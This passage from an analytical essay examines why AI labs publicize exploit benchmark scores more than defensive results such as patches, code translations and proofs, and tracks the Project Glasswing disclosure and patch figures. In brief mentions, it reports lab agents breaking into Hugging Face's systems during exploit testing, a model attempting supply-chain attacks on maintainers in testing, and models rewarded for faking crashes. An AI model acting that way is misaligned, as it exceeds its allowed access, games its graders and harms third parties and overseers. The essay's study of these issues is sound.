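| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

The table omits Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model that month, which has fewer restrictions than Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

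According to Epoch AI, the ExploitBench percentage is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, so a score of 100% does not mean that Astra can break into any browser. Astra's score also pools five attempts at each flaw, whereas the May results pooled three, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The flaws were public, so some of the answers may have been in Astra's training data.

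OpenAI had the same worry and built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Some of the drop from 100% may come from a stricter measure, since OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, not average progress through the capabilities. But Astra also used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorized. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in an outside test on real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra is clearly better at attack than its predecessor, but the perfect score exaggerates how complete the skill is.

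Small changes in setup can also change a score substantially. Wang and colleagues' count for GPT-5.5 works out to 13.4% of ExploitGym, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95% for the same model. Lee and Brumley sent models reminders during the test, such as to submit what they had or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained partial control of V8 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8.

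### Grading a patch, a translation and a proof

Defensive work can be graded automatically as well, though each kind leaves something for a person to judge.

| Result | What a program can check | What needs an expert | What can pass and still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Whether the attacker's code ran or the secret came out | Whether it used the intended flaw and would work outside the test | A break-in through a different flaw, or one that works only with defenses off |
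| Patch | Whether the old exploit fails and the program's tests still pass | Whether other routes to the flaw remain | A fix that stops one malicious picture but not a variant of it |
| Translation | Whether the new code compiles, passes the tests and matches the old code on sampled files | Which mismatches are improvements, and whether the "unsafe" parts are sound | Code that misbehaves on a file nobody tried |
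| Proof | Whether the program meets the specification | Whether the specification covers what users need | A library that never misuses memory because it rejects every picture |

A patch that stops the original exploit may still fail against a slightly changed one, so rerunning the exploit, the obvious test, can't show that the patch is complete. Even accepted patches can be incomplete, as *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, found. Some of the inputs its agents wrote to trigger a given flaw revealed that the official patch had not fully worked.

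A grader can guard against this by running several security tests on each patch alongside the program's ordinary tests. Luca Compagna of Endor Labs, a security company, runs a league table based on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. He reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) that Astra's code passed the functional tests 82.1% of the time but the security tests only 34.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better, with 87.2% and 36.9%. Endor Labs sells tools for securing code and has a reason to publicize such gaps, but the results fit the common experience that code can work and still be unsafe. They also show that Endor Labs has built a defensive grader and run it on the newest models within days of release.

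A grader can test a translation by running the original program and the new version on millions of generated files and comparing the results, but a good translation should not match the original everywhere, because the original contains the flaw. On the malicious picture, the C library overwrites memory, while the Rust library stops. A grader that counted every mismatch as an error would penalize the model for removing the vulnerability. Someone has to decide which differences are errors, and the model must not avoid Rust's checks by marking too much of its code "unsafe".

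Among defensive results, a machine-checked proof comes closest to the certainty of a working exploit. Once the checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it or follow its reasoning.

### Why proofs are a problem for the argument

If labs showed whatever they could score easily, they should be showing many proofs about software. Montenegro mentions proof checks and automated tests of code as the kind of easy verification that made models good at mathematics and programming. He says that defense offers "no equivalent", but by defense he mostly means confirming that a security product blocks attacks in practice or that an alert is real. Those judgments depend on the whole environment and on what attackers try next.

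His argument is convincing for that kind of defense. It gives a good reason why labs have not published the record of stopped attacks that Taggart asked for, since an attack that a model prevented can look the same from outside as one that never came. The argument explains a shortage of translations and proofs much less well. Montenegro expects defenders to turn toward protections whose success they can check, such as patches and phishing-resistant logins, and a proof of memory safety would also fit his list.

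One possible reply is that the specification takes the most work. Wang and colleagues set the same goal, getting the secret, for all 898 flaws, while a full proof of correctness needs a different specification for each program. If the model writes the specification itself, it can choose one that is easy to meet. For example, if the specification only requires that a library never write outside its memory, the proof checker will accept a library that rejects every picture. An expert has to read the specification and decide whether it requires enough, which is slow and hard to automate.

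But this reply is weaker for memory errors, which account for many of the serious flaws in C and C++ code. The rule that no file may make the code write outside its memory is nearly the same for every image library. A lab could score thousands of attempts by checking that rule and running each library's existing tests, which would fail a library that rejected every file. The proofs might still be hard to write, but judging them would not be the obstacle.

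The more promising explanation is legibility, which is how easily an outsider can see that a result is real and why it matters. This differs from how easily a machine can check the result. A computer can fully verify a proof about an image library, but a journalist or bank executive still won't know whether the proof was difficult or whether it matters. They can understand an attack in which a picture takes over a phone, even if they know no programming. A proof is valuable because of what it prevents, so the outsider has to imagine what would have happened without it.

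OpenAI's launch post for Astra suggests that labs are willing to showcase proofs. It announces two new results about prime numbers, including a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best known figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. Readers who can't follow the proof can still see that 186 is smaller than 240 and that people had been trying to lower the figure for a long time. The post's cybersecurity section, however, is mainly about exploits. There is no famous list of unproved software libraries, so a lab that proved one correct would first have to explain why it chose that one.

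The launch of Mythos Preview also suggests that offensive showcases are favored because their results are easy to appreciate, rather than easy to check. Cheng and colleagues recall that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model at the time, so Anthropic measured it by having it search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. They call such evaluations "helpful for showcasing a model's capabilities" but would have preferred precise benchmarks. Anthropic's best-known offensive showcase therefore relied heavily on results that took experts a long time to confirm, though some, such as a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system famous for its security, were easy to appreciate.

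Some attack results are also hard to understand. The middle tiers of ExploitBench are as easy to check as the top one, but hardly anyone outside the field would know what they mean. Anyone can understand SCONE-bench's $35 million, even though the money was simulated and 12 contracts are a small sample. BountyBench, which Menders describes, contains 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485, and it scores finding, exploiting and patching separately. Using it, a lab could report the dollar value of the flaws its model patched as easily as the value of those it exploited.

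Insofar as this argument relies on results being easy for outsiders to understand, it is close to the view that labs want attention. A lab may choose such a result to impress customers or to help governments grasp a danger in time, so the preference doesn't reveal the motive.

### Graders as training signals

Graders may also influence what models can do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company trains its reasoning models this way. The method needs a grader that can run thousands of times without human involvement, and the graders in ExploitBench and ExploitGym come close. If labs have more such graders for attack than for defense, their models could become better attackers without anyone intending it.

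A bad grader does more harm in training than in testing, because a model that finds a way to fake a crash gets rewarded for it. Running a hacking task thousands of times is also risky. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym in July when they compromised Hugging Face's systems.

It is much less certain that easy scoring has made models better at attack. Labs seldom disclose which tasks they train on. In July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained for computer security, and attributed the model's security skills to general improvement. A company may be reluctant to say that it trained a model to hack, but the account is plausible, because finding and using a flaw requires the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Opus 5 then scored 70% on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's account is right, a model can become a capable attacker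 without being trained on scored attack tasks.

OpenAI's specialized model provides some evidence to the contrary. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, about 14 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. Some of the gain could come from refusing fewer tasks, since Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals by the earlier GPT-5.4 even with its safety filters off. The rest may well come from training, though not necessarily on exploits.

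The historical claim in Montenegro's title is also doubtful. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 was better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so that model, at least, learned much of the defensive work first. A lab could also use an exploit grader to train defenders, by rewarding a model for patches that make every known exploit fail while the program still passes its own tests.

Progress between OpenAI's last two models doesn't clearly favor attack. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the ExploitGym score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, and the pass rate on Compagna's security tests rose from 20.1% to 34.1%. These tests measure different things, and attack skill rose far more on OpenAI's newer V8 flaws. But Montenegro expects more capable models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it, and it would be surprising for a defensive score to rise by more than half in one generation if defenders had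 nothing to learn from.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

A fairer comparison would have the same model attack and defend identical computers. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), running 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security competitions. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent defending its own computer and another attacking the opponents' computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

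Across the 46 team runs, the attackers broke in 13 times (28.3%) and the defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%), a statistically significant difference in favor of defense. But a patch is of little use if it takes down the service it was meant to protect, and defenders often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them. The defenders patched a flaw and kept the service running without interruption in only 11 runs (23.9%). They also kept the attackers out for the whole match in only 7 of the 46 runs (15.2%).

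Attack did slightly better than defense by either stricter standard, but neither difference is statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, though 46 runs are too few to support that claim. When they compare break-ins with patches that kept the service running, they put the attackers' advantage between −13.6 and +22.3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial advantage for either side.

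The defenders also started with full administrator access to their own computer, while the attackers had only a network address. This is realistic, since owners control their own machines, but it makes the two success rates hard to compare. Attacks that need several steps may also have run out of time, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the seven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software the agents ran on, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders. Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than later models that can exploit hardened browsers, so the result is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defense today.

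The competition's scoring nevertheless illustrates the problem with measuring defense. The platform automatically checked whether each team's services were still running and awarded up to 200 points for that. In four of the 23 matches, neither team found a flaw, patched anything or broke into the other's computer, yet both received all 200 points. A team that had found and closed every hole would have scored the same. To tell such teams apart, the organizers would have needed a list of the flaws in each computer, which Hack The Box did not provide, or a much better attacker.

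## The view that labs have a duty to report dangerous skills

A company that learns its product could help criminals break into hospitals ought to tell people, and nobody would expect it to start with the product's benefits. Labs make a similar argument for publishing attack results, saying they measure attack skills because that is where the danger lies and publish the results so that others can prepare.

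OpenAI acted on this reasoning in August 2026. Its staff concluded that they could not rule out the most dangerous level of cyber skill in Astra, then an unreleased model. They announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), explaining that the public and security specialists should know. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

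This explanation treats several separate duties as one. A lab might have a duty to test for dangerous skills, report them to a government, disclose them to the public, or show a working exploit. The case for testing is much stronger than the case for putting an exploit at the top of a launch post.

### How the safety frameworks define danger

Most leading labs have a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous skills and promises extra precautions once a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The level of skill that triggers the precautions is called a threshold, and a lab can't tell whether a model has reached it without testing for that skill.

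OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for computer security, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a model is High if it can develop zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) to break into well-defended systems remotely, or if it can give meaningful help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial site. A model is Critical, the level OpenAI could not rule out for Astra, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

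OpenAI has to let a model attack something to learn whether the model has crossed either line, because it couldn't tell from any number of patched flaws. It also treats any single set of results as a minimum, since better tools or instructions might bring out more skill, so it has reason to test again after a low score.

These tests can slow a lab's own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra warning, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for these measures, so the Astra result can't account for all of them. But a company that ran attack tests only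 for publicity would have had little reason to delay its own training because of one.

The results were also useful publicity. By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical threshold, and it planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber skills to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both labs as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe, and a Critical rating is relevant to both audiences.

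Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR lists in its version 3.0, also sets its cyber threshold by how much a model could help attackers. Surprisingly, none of the four thresholds in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. The changelog records no removal of a cyber threshold since the version in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The policy therefore seems not to have required the Mythos Preview demonstration, Anthropic's best-known offensive one.

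Anthropic does have tiers for cyberattack skill, but they are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law.

### What the laws require

The law is SB 53, in force since January 2026. As Anthropic summarizes it, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they deploy powerful new models, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

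OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what one lab thinks such a document should contain. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice, and it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It sorts cyber skill into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model offers an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
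| 2 | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| 3 | Roughly what the Preparedness Framework calls Critical |

A model that became much better at repairing software, and no better at breaking into it, would stay in the same tier.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a sample policy for an imaginary lab. The lab must always assess four risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's example of a tier is a model that succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR adds that the Code doesn't prescribe how to define the tiers, so a lab could presumably report defensive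 skill beside them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

None of the three appears to require a measure of defensive benefit. Labs do have to describe their safeguards, but tests of those show whether a model refuses to help attackers, not whether it can protect an image library. Medicine has a better arrangement, since regulators want both evidence that a drug works and a list of its side effects, while the AI rules mainly cover risks.

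Anthropic's voluntary policy comes a little closer to covering defensive skills, because it requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Evidence of how many flaws a model can fix, or how well it can translate C into Rust, would be obvious to include, although the policy doesn't require it.

The law makes labs assess attack skill, but labs had defined the danger that way before legislators did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, notes that the labs' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wants more rules of this kind. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of the largest models be required to test them for four catastrophic risks, including cyber risk, and tell the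 public what they find.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Warning the public is part of the job of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for harm that people could do with the company's models. Most security red teams instead attack their employer's systems. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the team had about 15 researchers and explicit instructions to publicize its findings. Logan Graham, who helped found the team in 2022, knew of no other team with the job of finding such risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them".

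In August 2025 the team started its own blog and made its first public appearance at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Keane Lucas, one of its researchers, showed that Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He also showed it failing, for example by making up the secret codes that contestants have to steal. He concluded that defenders needed to start using the same tools. Labs that act on a duty to warn tend to do as he did and use evidence about attack to support advice about defense.

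The team then belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a cofounder, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Clark called this "a very intentional decision" and said the team's purpose was to produce evidence to guide both the company and public debate. He also used its results to forecast AI progress in general. Scores on the team's unpublished tests, which included long and complex attack tasks, kept rising, and Clark said they were the basis for Anthropic's prediction to the White House of very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Officials could therefore use attack scores to judge how fast AI was advancing as well as how dangerous it was.

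Two outsiders told Goldman that the arrangement also served the company. Jen Weedon, who studies AI red-teaming at Columbia University, thought placing the team under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense technology executive, had seen companies that put safety and transparency first later help shape the rules. In her experience, the trust this earns also determines who gets the most valuable government work.

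Clark partly agreed. He expected the team's work to lead to a far larger market for AI, though he said its main purpose was to produce insights about safety. Weedon and Anderson were describing incentives and did not accuse the team of exaggerating. Their account is compatible with Clark's, because a team can believe its warnings while working for a company that profits from them.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggested the harder test of whether Anthropic would put legitimate security concerns ahead of its business. Keeping Mythos Preview from general release counts in the company's favor, though it gave up less because it has paying partners.

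In the team's work on nuclear weapons, by comparison, Anthropic and the US Department of Energy tested whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information and found that it would not. They then built a tool that flags potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear topics. The blog covered this partnership, so a mandate to publicize risks evidently also allows publishing reassuring results and protections.

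In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with its researchers on economics and AI's social effects. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that Clark would lead the institute as head of public benefit. A separate Public Policy team, under Sarah Heck, would draft proposals for lawmakers and open an office in Washington. Formally, this answers part of Weedon's concern, because the people who test for danger no longer sit in the same division as the people who lobby. But the testers kept the same boss, and they evidently kept publishing, since the technical post on Mythos Preview came out four weeks later.

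### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A warning from Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 lets us separate the duty to report from the wish to impress. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and digital signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the companies. The same day Anthropic and OpenAI signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) with six other technology companies. The statement called on organizations to switch as soon as possible, but did not mention that two of the signatories had made the discoveries.

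The companies acknowledged it three days later, in a second statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Researchers at each lab had been testing unreleased models when they separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. According to the companies, the public was in no immediate danger, and the US government's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They had told the government promptly. They did not name any algorithm or model, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also moved the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

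This announcement does not fit well with the view that labs publicize attacks mainly for attention. The call to action came first and listed the labs among eight names, and the later statement played down the danger. The labs did not show an exploit, so the announcement counts as flaw finding rather than an offensive demonstration. It is the clearest case of a lab reporting a dangerous skill as a duty would require, by telling the people who have to act and giving them a defense to adopt.

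The labs had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, however, so the restraint was not entirely their own. They also used the occasion to argue a policy point, quoting a prominent cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as opposition to limits on such work by US companies. Investors and rivals also learn, even from a vague statement, that both labs have unreleased models capable of new cryptographic research.

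Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, explained one attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic has also released research on possible weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but Johnson says this research does not justify abandoning them. The company seems to publish its methods when nobody would be hurt and to withhold them when people depend on the algorithm. This is a sensible rule, and it allows a lab to warn the public without demonstrating the attack.

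But a warning without details leads to rumors. Johnson described the disclosure as messy and confusing. Nobody outside a small circle knew whether the weaknesses only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke an algorithm completely, and people online spread rumors that banks and large parts of the internet would soon be exposed. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These two methods protect web traffic and online banking.

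The best argument for showing exploits is that people ignore warnings they can't check, or panic, and a working exploit settles whether the danger is real. In December the NSA and British officials could vouch for the labs. A lab without such backing would have to offer its own evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

### Attack scores without defensive ones

The duty to report explains the attack scores in system cards well. A lab that has promised to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of attack skill should show how close its model is to that level, as Google and Meta did even when their models scored zero.

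A duty to report dangerous skills does less to explain what labs choose to put first. OpenAI's December 2025 post on strengthening cyber resilience mostly describes help for defenders, including Aardvark, a tool that finds flaws and proposes patches, and a program to give defenders access to stronger models. Yet the only scores in the post are for capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden code. These scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI wrote that Aardvark had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but did not say how many or what share of its patches maintainers had accepted.

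A duty to warn did not stop OpenAI from publishing those numbers. A lab with limited time has a fair reason to test for danger first, because an unreported danger can do more harm than an unreported benefit, but that reason gets weaker as labs grow. A warning is also less useful without defensive results. A hospital that hears a new model can break into hardened systems needs to know whether the same model can repair its software before someone else attacks it, which an attack score alone doesn't show.

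## The view that finding flaws is already defense

According to a fourth explanation, labs do not favor attack, because finding flaws is already part of defense. Somebody has to find the missing check in the image library before anybody can add it, and it is better if a criminal doesn't find it first. On this view, a lab that announces thousands of flaws in widely used software is doing defensive work in public, and critics are wrong to classify that work as attack.

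The argument is sound up to the point where a flaw is found. After that, it depends on how many of the flaws get fixed. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, has now run long enough for outsiders to check how many have been.

### Who needs to find flaws

Rohlf objects to policies that treat defenders only as people who watch for intrusions. His definition also includes engineers who find flaws while they are still writing a program, which keeps the vulnerable version from reaching users. AI lets them do this faster and across more code, so he expects it to help defense considerably more than offense. His argument best fits companies that check their own code before release. When a lab scans software that already runs on millions of machines, finding a flaw prevents nothing by itself, and the lab usually can't fix it.

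Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, also defend exploitation. They argue that most organizations have been safe partly because skilled attackers are scarce. A tailored break-in can take months of expert work, so attackers save it for valuable targets. AI agents remove that protection because they can attack thousands of small targets at almost no cost per attempt and make a profit even if most fail. Refusals and filters won't stop this, since an attacker can download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it. Defenders therefore need agents that attack copies of their systems to learn which flaws an attacker would really use.

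Zhuo and colleagues would train these agents in simulated networks, where an exploit clearly works or fails, and keep them there. Records of their attacks would help train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair, and developers could safely release those. In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues thought most AI developers avoided offensive work altogether, which is the opposite of Taggart's complaint.

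Such agents have proved hard to contain, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Zhuo and colleagues answer the objections that the training may prove too difficult, that criminals may not adopt AI agents, and that AI progress may stall. But they don't consider whether anyone will have time to fix the flaws the agents find, and simply expect better discovery to speed up patching.

### Giving defenders access first

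If the same skill helps attackers and defenders, it matters who gets it first. Under differential access, a lab gives a capable model only to vetted defenders, and admits fewer people as the model becomes more dangerous. If the lab withheld the model from everyone, attackers could still steal a model or use a slightly weaker one that anyone can download, while hospitals and software makers would not have the lab's model. But some of the defenders who most need help, such as small hospitals, lack the staff to use it.

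Glasswing started with about 50 organizations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised that operators of essential infrastructure, open-source maintainers and safety testers would come next. Then on October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened the company's most capable models to security professionals in three tiers, which Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes in detail:

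| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Essential services of any size, including regional hospitals; smaller security firms; open-source maintainers; researchers who have reported flaws before | Responding to incidents, taking malware apart, analyzing and confirming suspected flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | The same, plus authorized penetration testing |
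| Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight software, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks |

Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier. Anthropic tested the boundaries with simulated multi-stage attacks. Its safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50. So Anthropic evidently thinks it can separate much of defense from attack. A hospital can use the model to confirm a suspected flaw without getting one that will carry out a whole break-in. That supports Rohlf's view that finding flaws belongs to defense, but it counts against the idea that every defender needs all of an attacker's skills.

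How much a head start helps defenders depends on how many flaws they fix before it ends, and this one was short. By September, less than five months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed Mythos Preview on the exploit benchmarks, although OpenAI also limited who could use the model's strongest cyber skills.

### What happened to the flaws in open-source code

Anthropic published Glasswing's first results on May 22, about six weeks after the launch. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

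| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | Everything the model flagged, at any severity |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model's own estimate |
| Assessed | 1,752 | Flaws from the 6,202 that outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, had checked |
| Valid | 1,587 | Assessed flaws that were real; reviewers confirmed 1,094 as high or critical |
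| Disclosed | 530 | High or critical flaws that maintainers had heard about |
| Patched | 75 | Disclosed flaws that maintainers had fixed |

Of the 6,202 candidate flaws, 1,752 had been assessed, and 1,587 of those were valid. Nobody had yet assessed the other 4,450, so they don't count as false alarms. The 530 disclosed flaws didn't all come from the 1,587 valid ones. They include 175 that only the model had rated, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them.

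Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across all severities the share was 6%, based on the 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches listed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. Dividing 75 by 23,019 gives 0.3%, but that is not a repair rate, because maintainers had never heard of most of the 23,019.

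In its newest public dashboard figures, from November 2, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 suspected flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12%. The patched share has doubled since May, but the number of reports without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Not all of those need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review.

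A second backlog has formed before the reports go out. Only 1,862 reports went through review, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Other people had already reported some of the remaining flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has lacked the capacity to report many others, which are no safer than before the model found them.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day window, the company was probably missing patches released without a public notice, and the security world was overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because the window for all 1,596 of the May reports closed in August. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Even if all of them fixed flaws from the May batch, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of it. Some of the rest may have been false alarms or silent fixes,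 but the overload is now the main explanation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the project since April. He thinks AI is valuable for finding flaws, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the low number of repairs "a staggering failure". He counts 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since September.

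His count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that the company keeps beside the dashboard. He is right that Anthropic should reconcile the two, because their totals differ widely. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in September. In November the dashboard total was 629, so maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws while the ledger gained 15. Garrity has also traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger is probably out of date, and repairs have not stalled.

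He also misreads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the company had been counting some flaws twice. Garrity's September analysis offers better evidence for his point, since it lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

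His doubts about quality are more convincing. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The model also rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The contractors who checked a sample for Anthropic in April agreed with the model far more often, but maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings deserve more weight.

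In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to having to trust the company. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure windows have closed, along with the fingerprints that let outsiders check them. A commenter on Schneier's post passed on the question of why Anthropic doesn't attach a patch to each report. A maintainer would still have to check a patch that the model wrote, but that may be quicker than writing one from scratch.

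### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws own the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

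The strongest comparison is between companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and open-source maintainers. The companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, rather than Mythos Preview. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is because businesses can repair their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful exchange of private reports. The flaws in the two groups may also have differed in how hard they were to fix, but the gap is large enough that ownership must matter.

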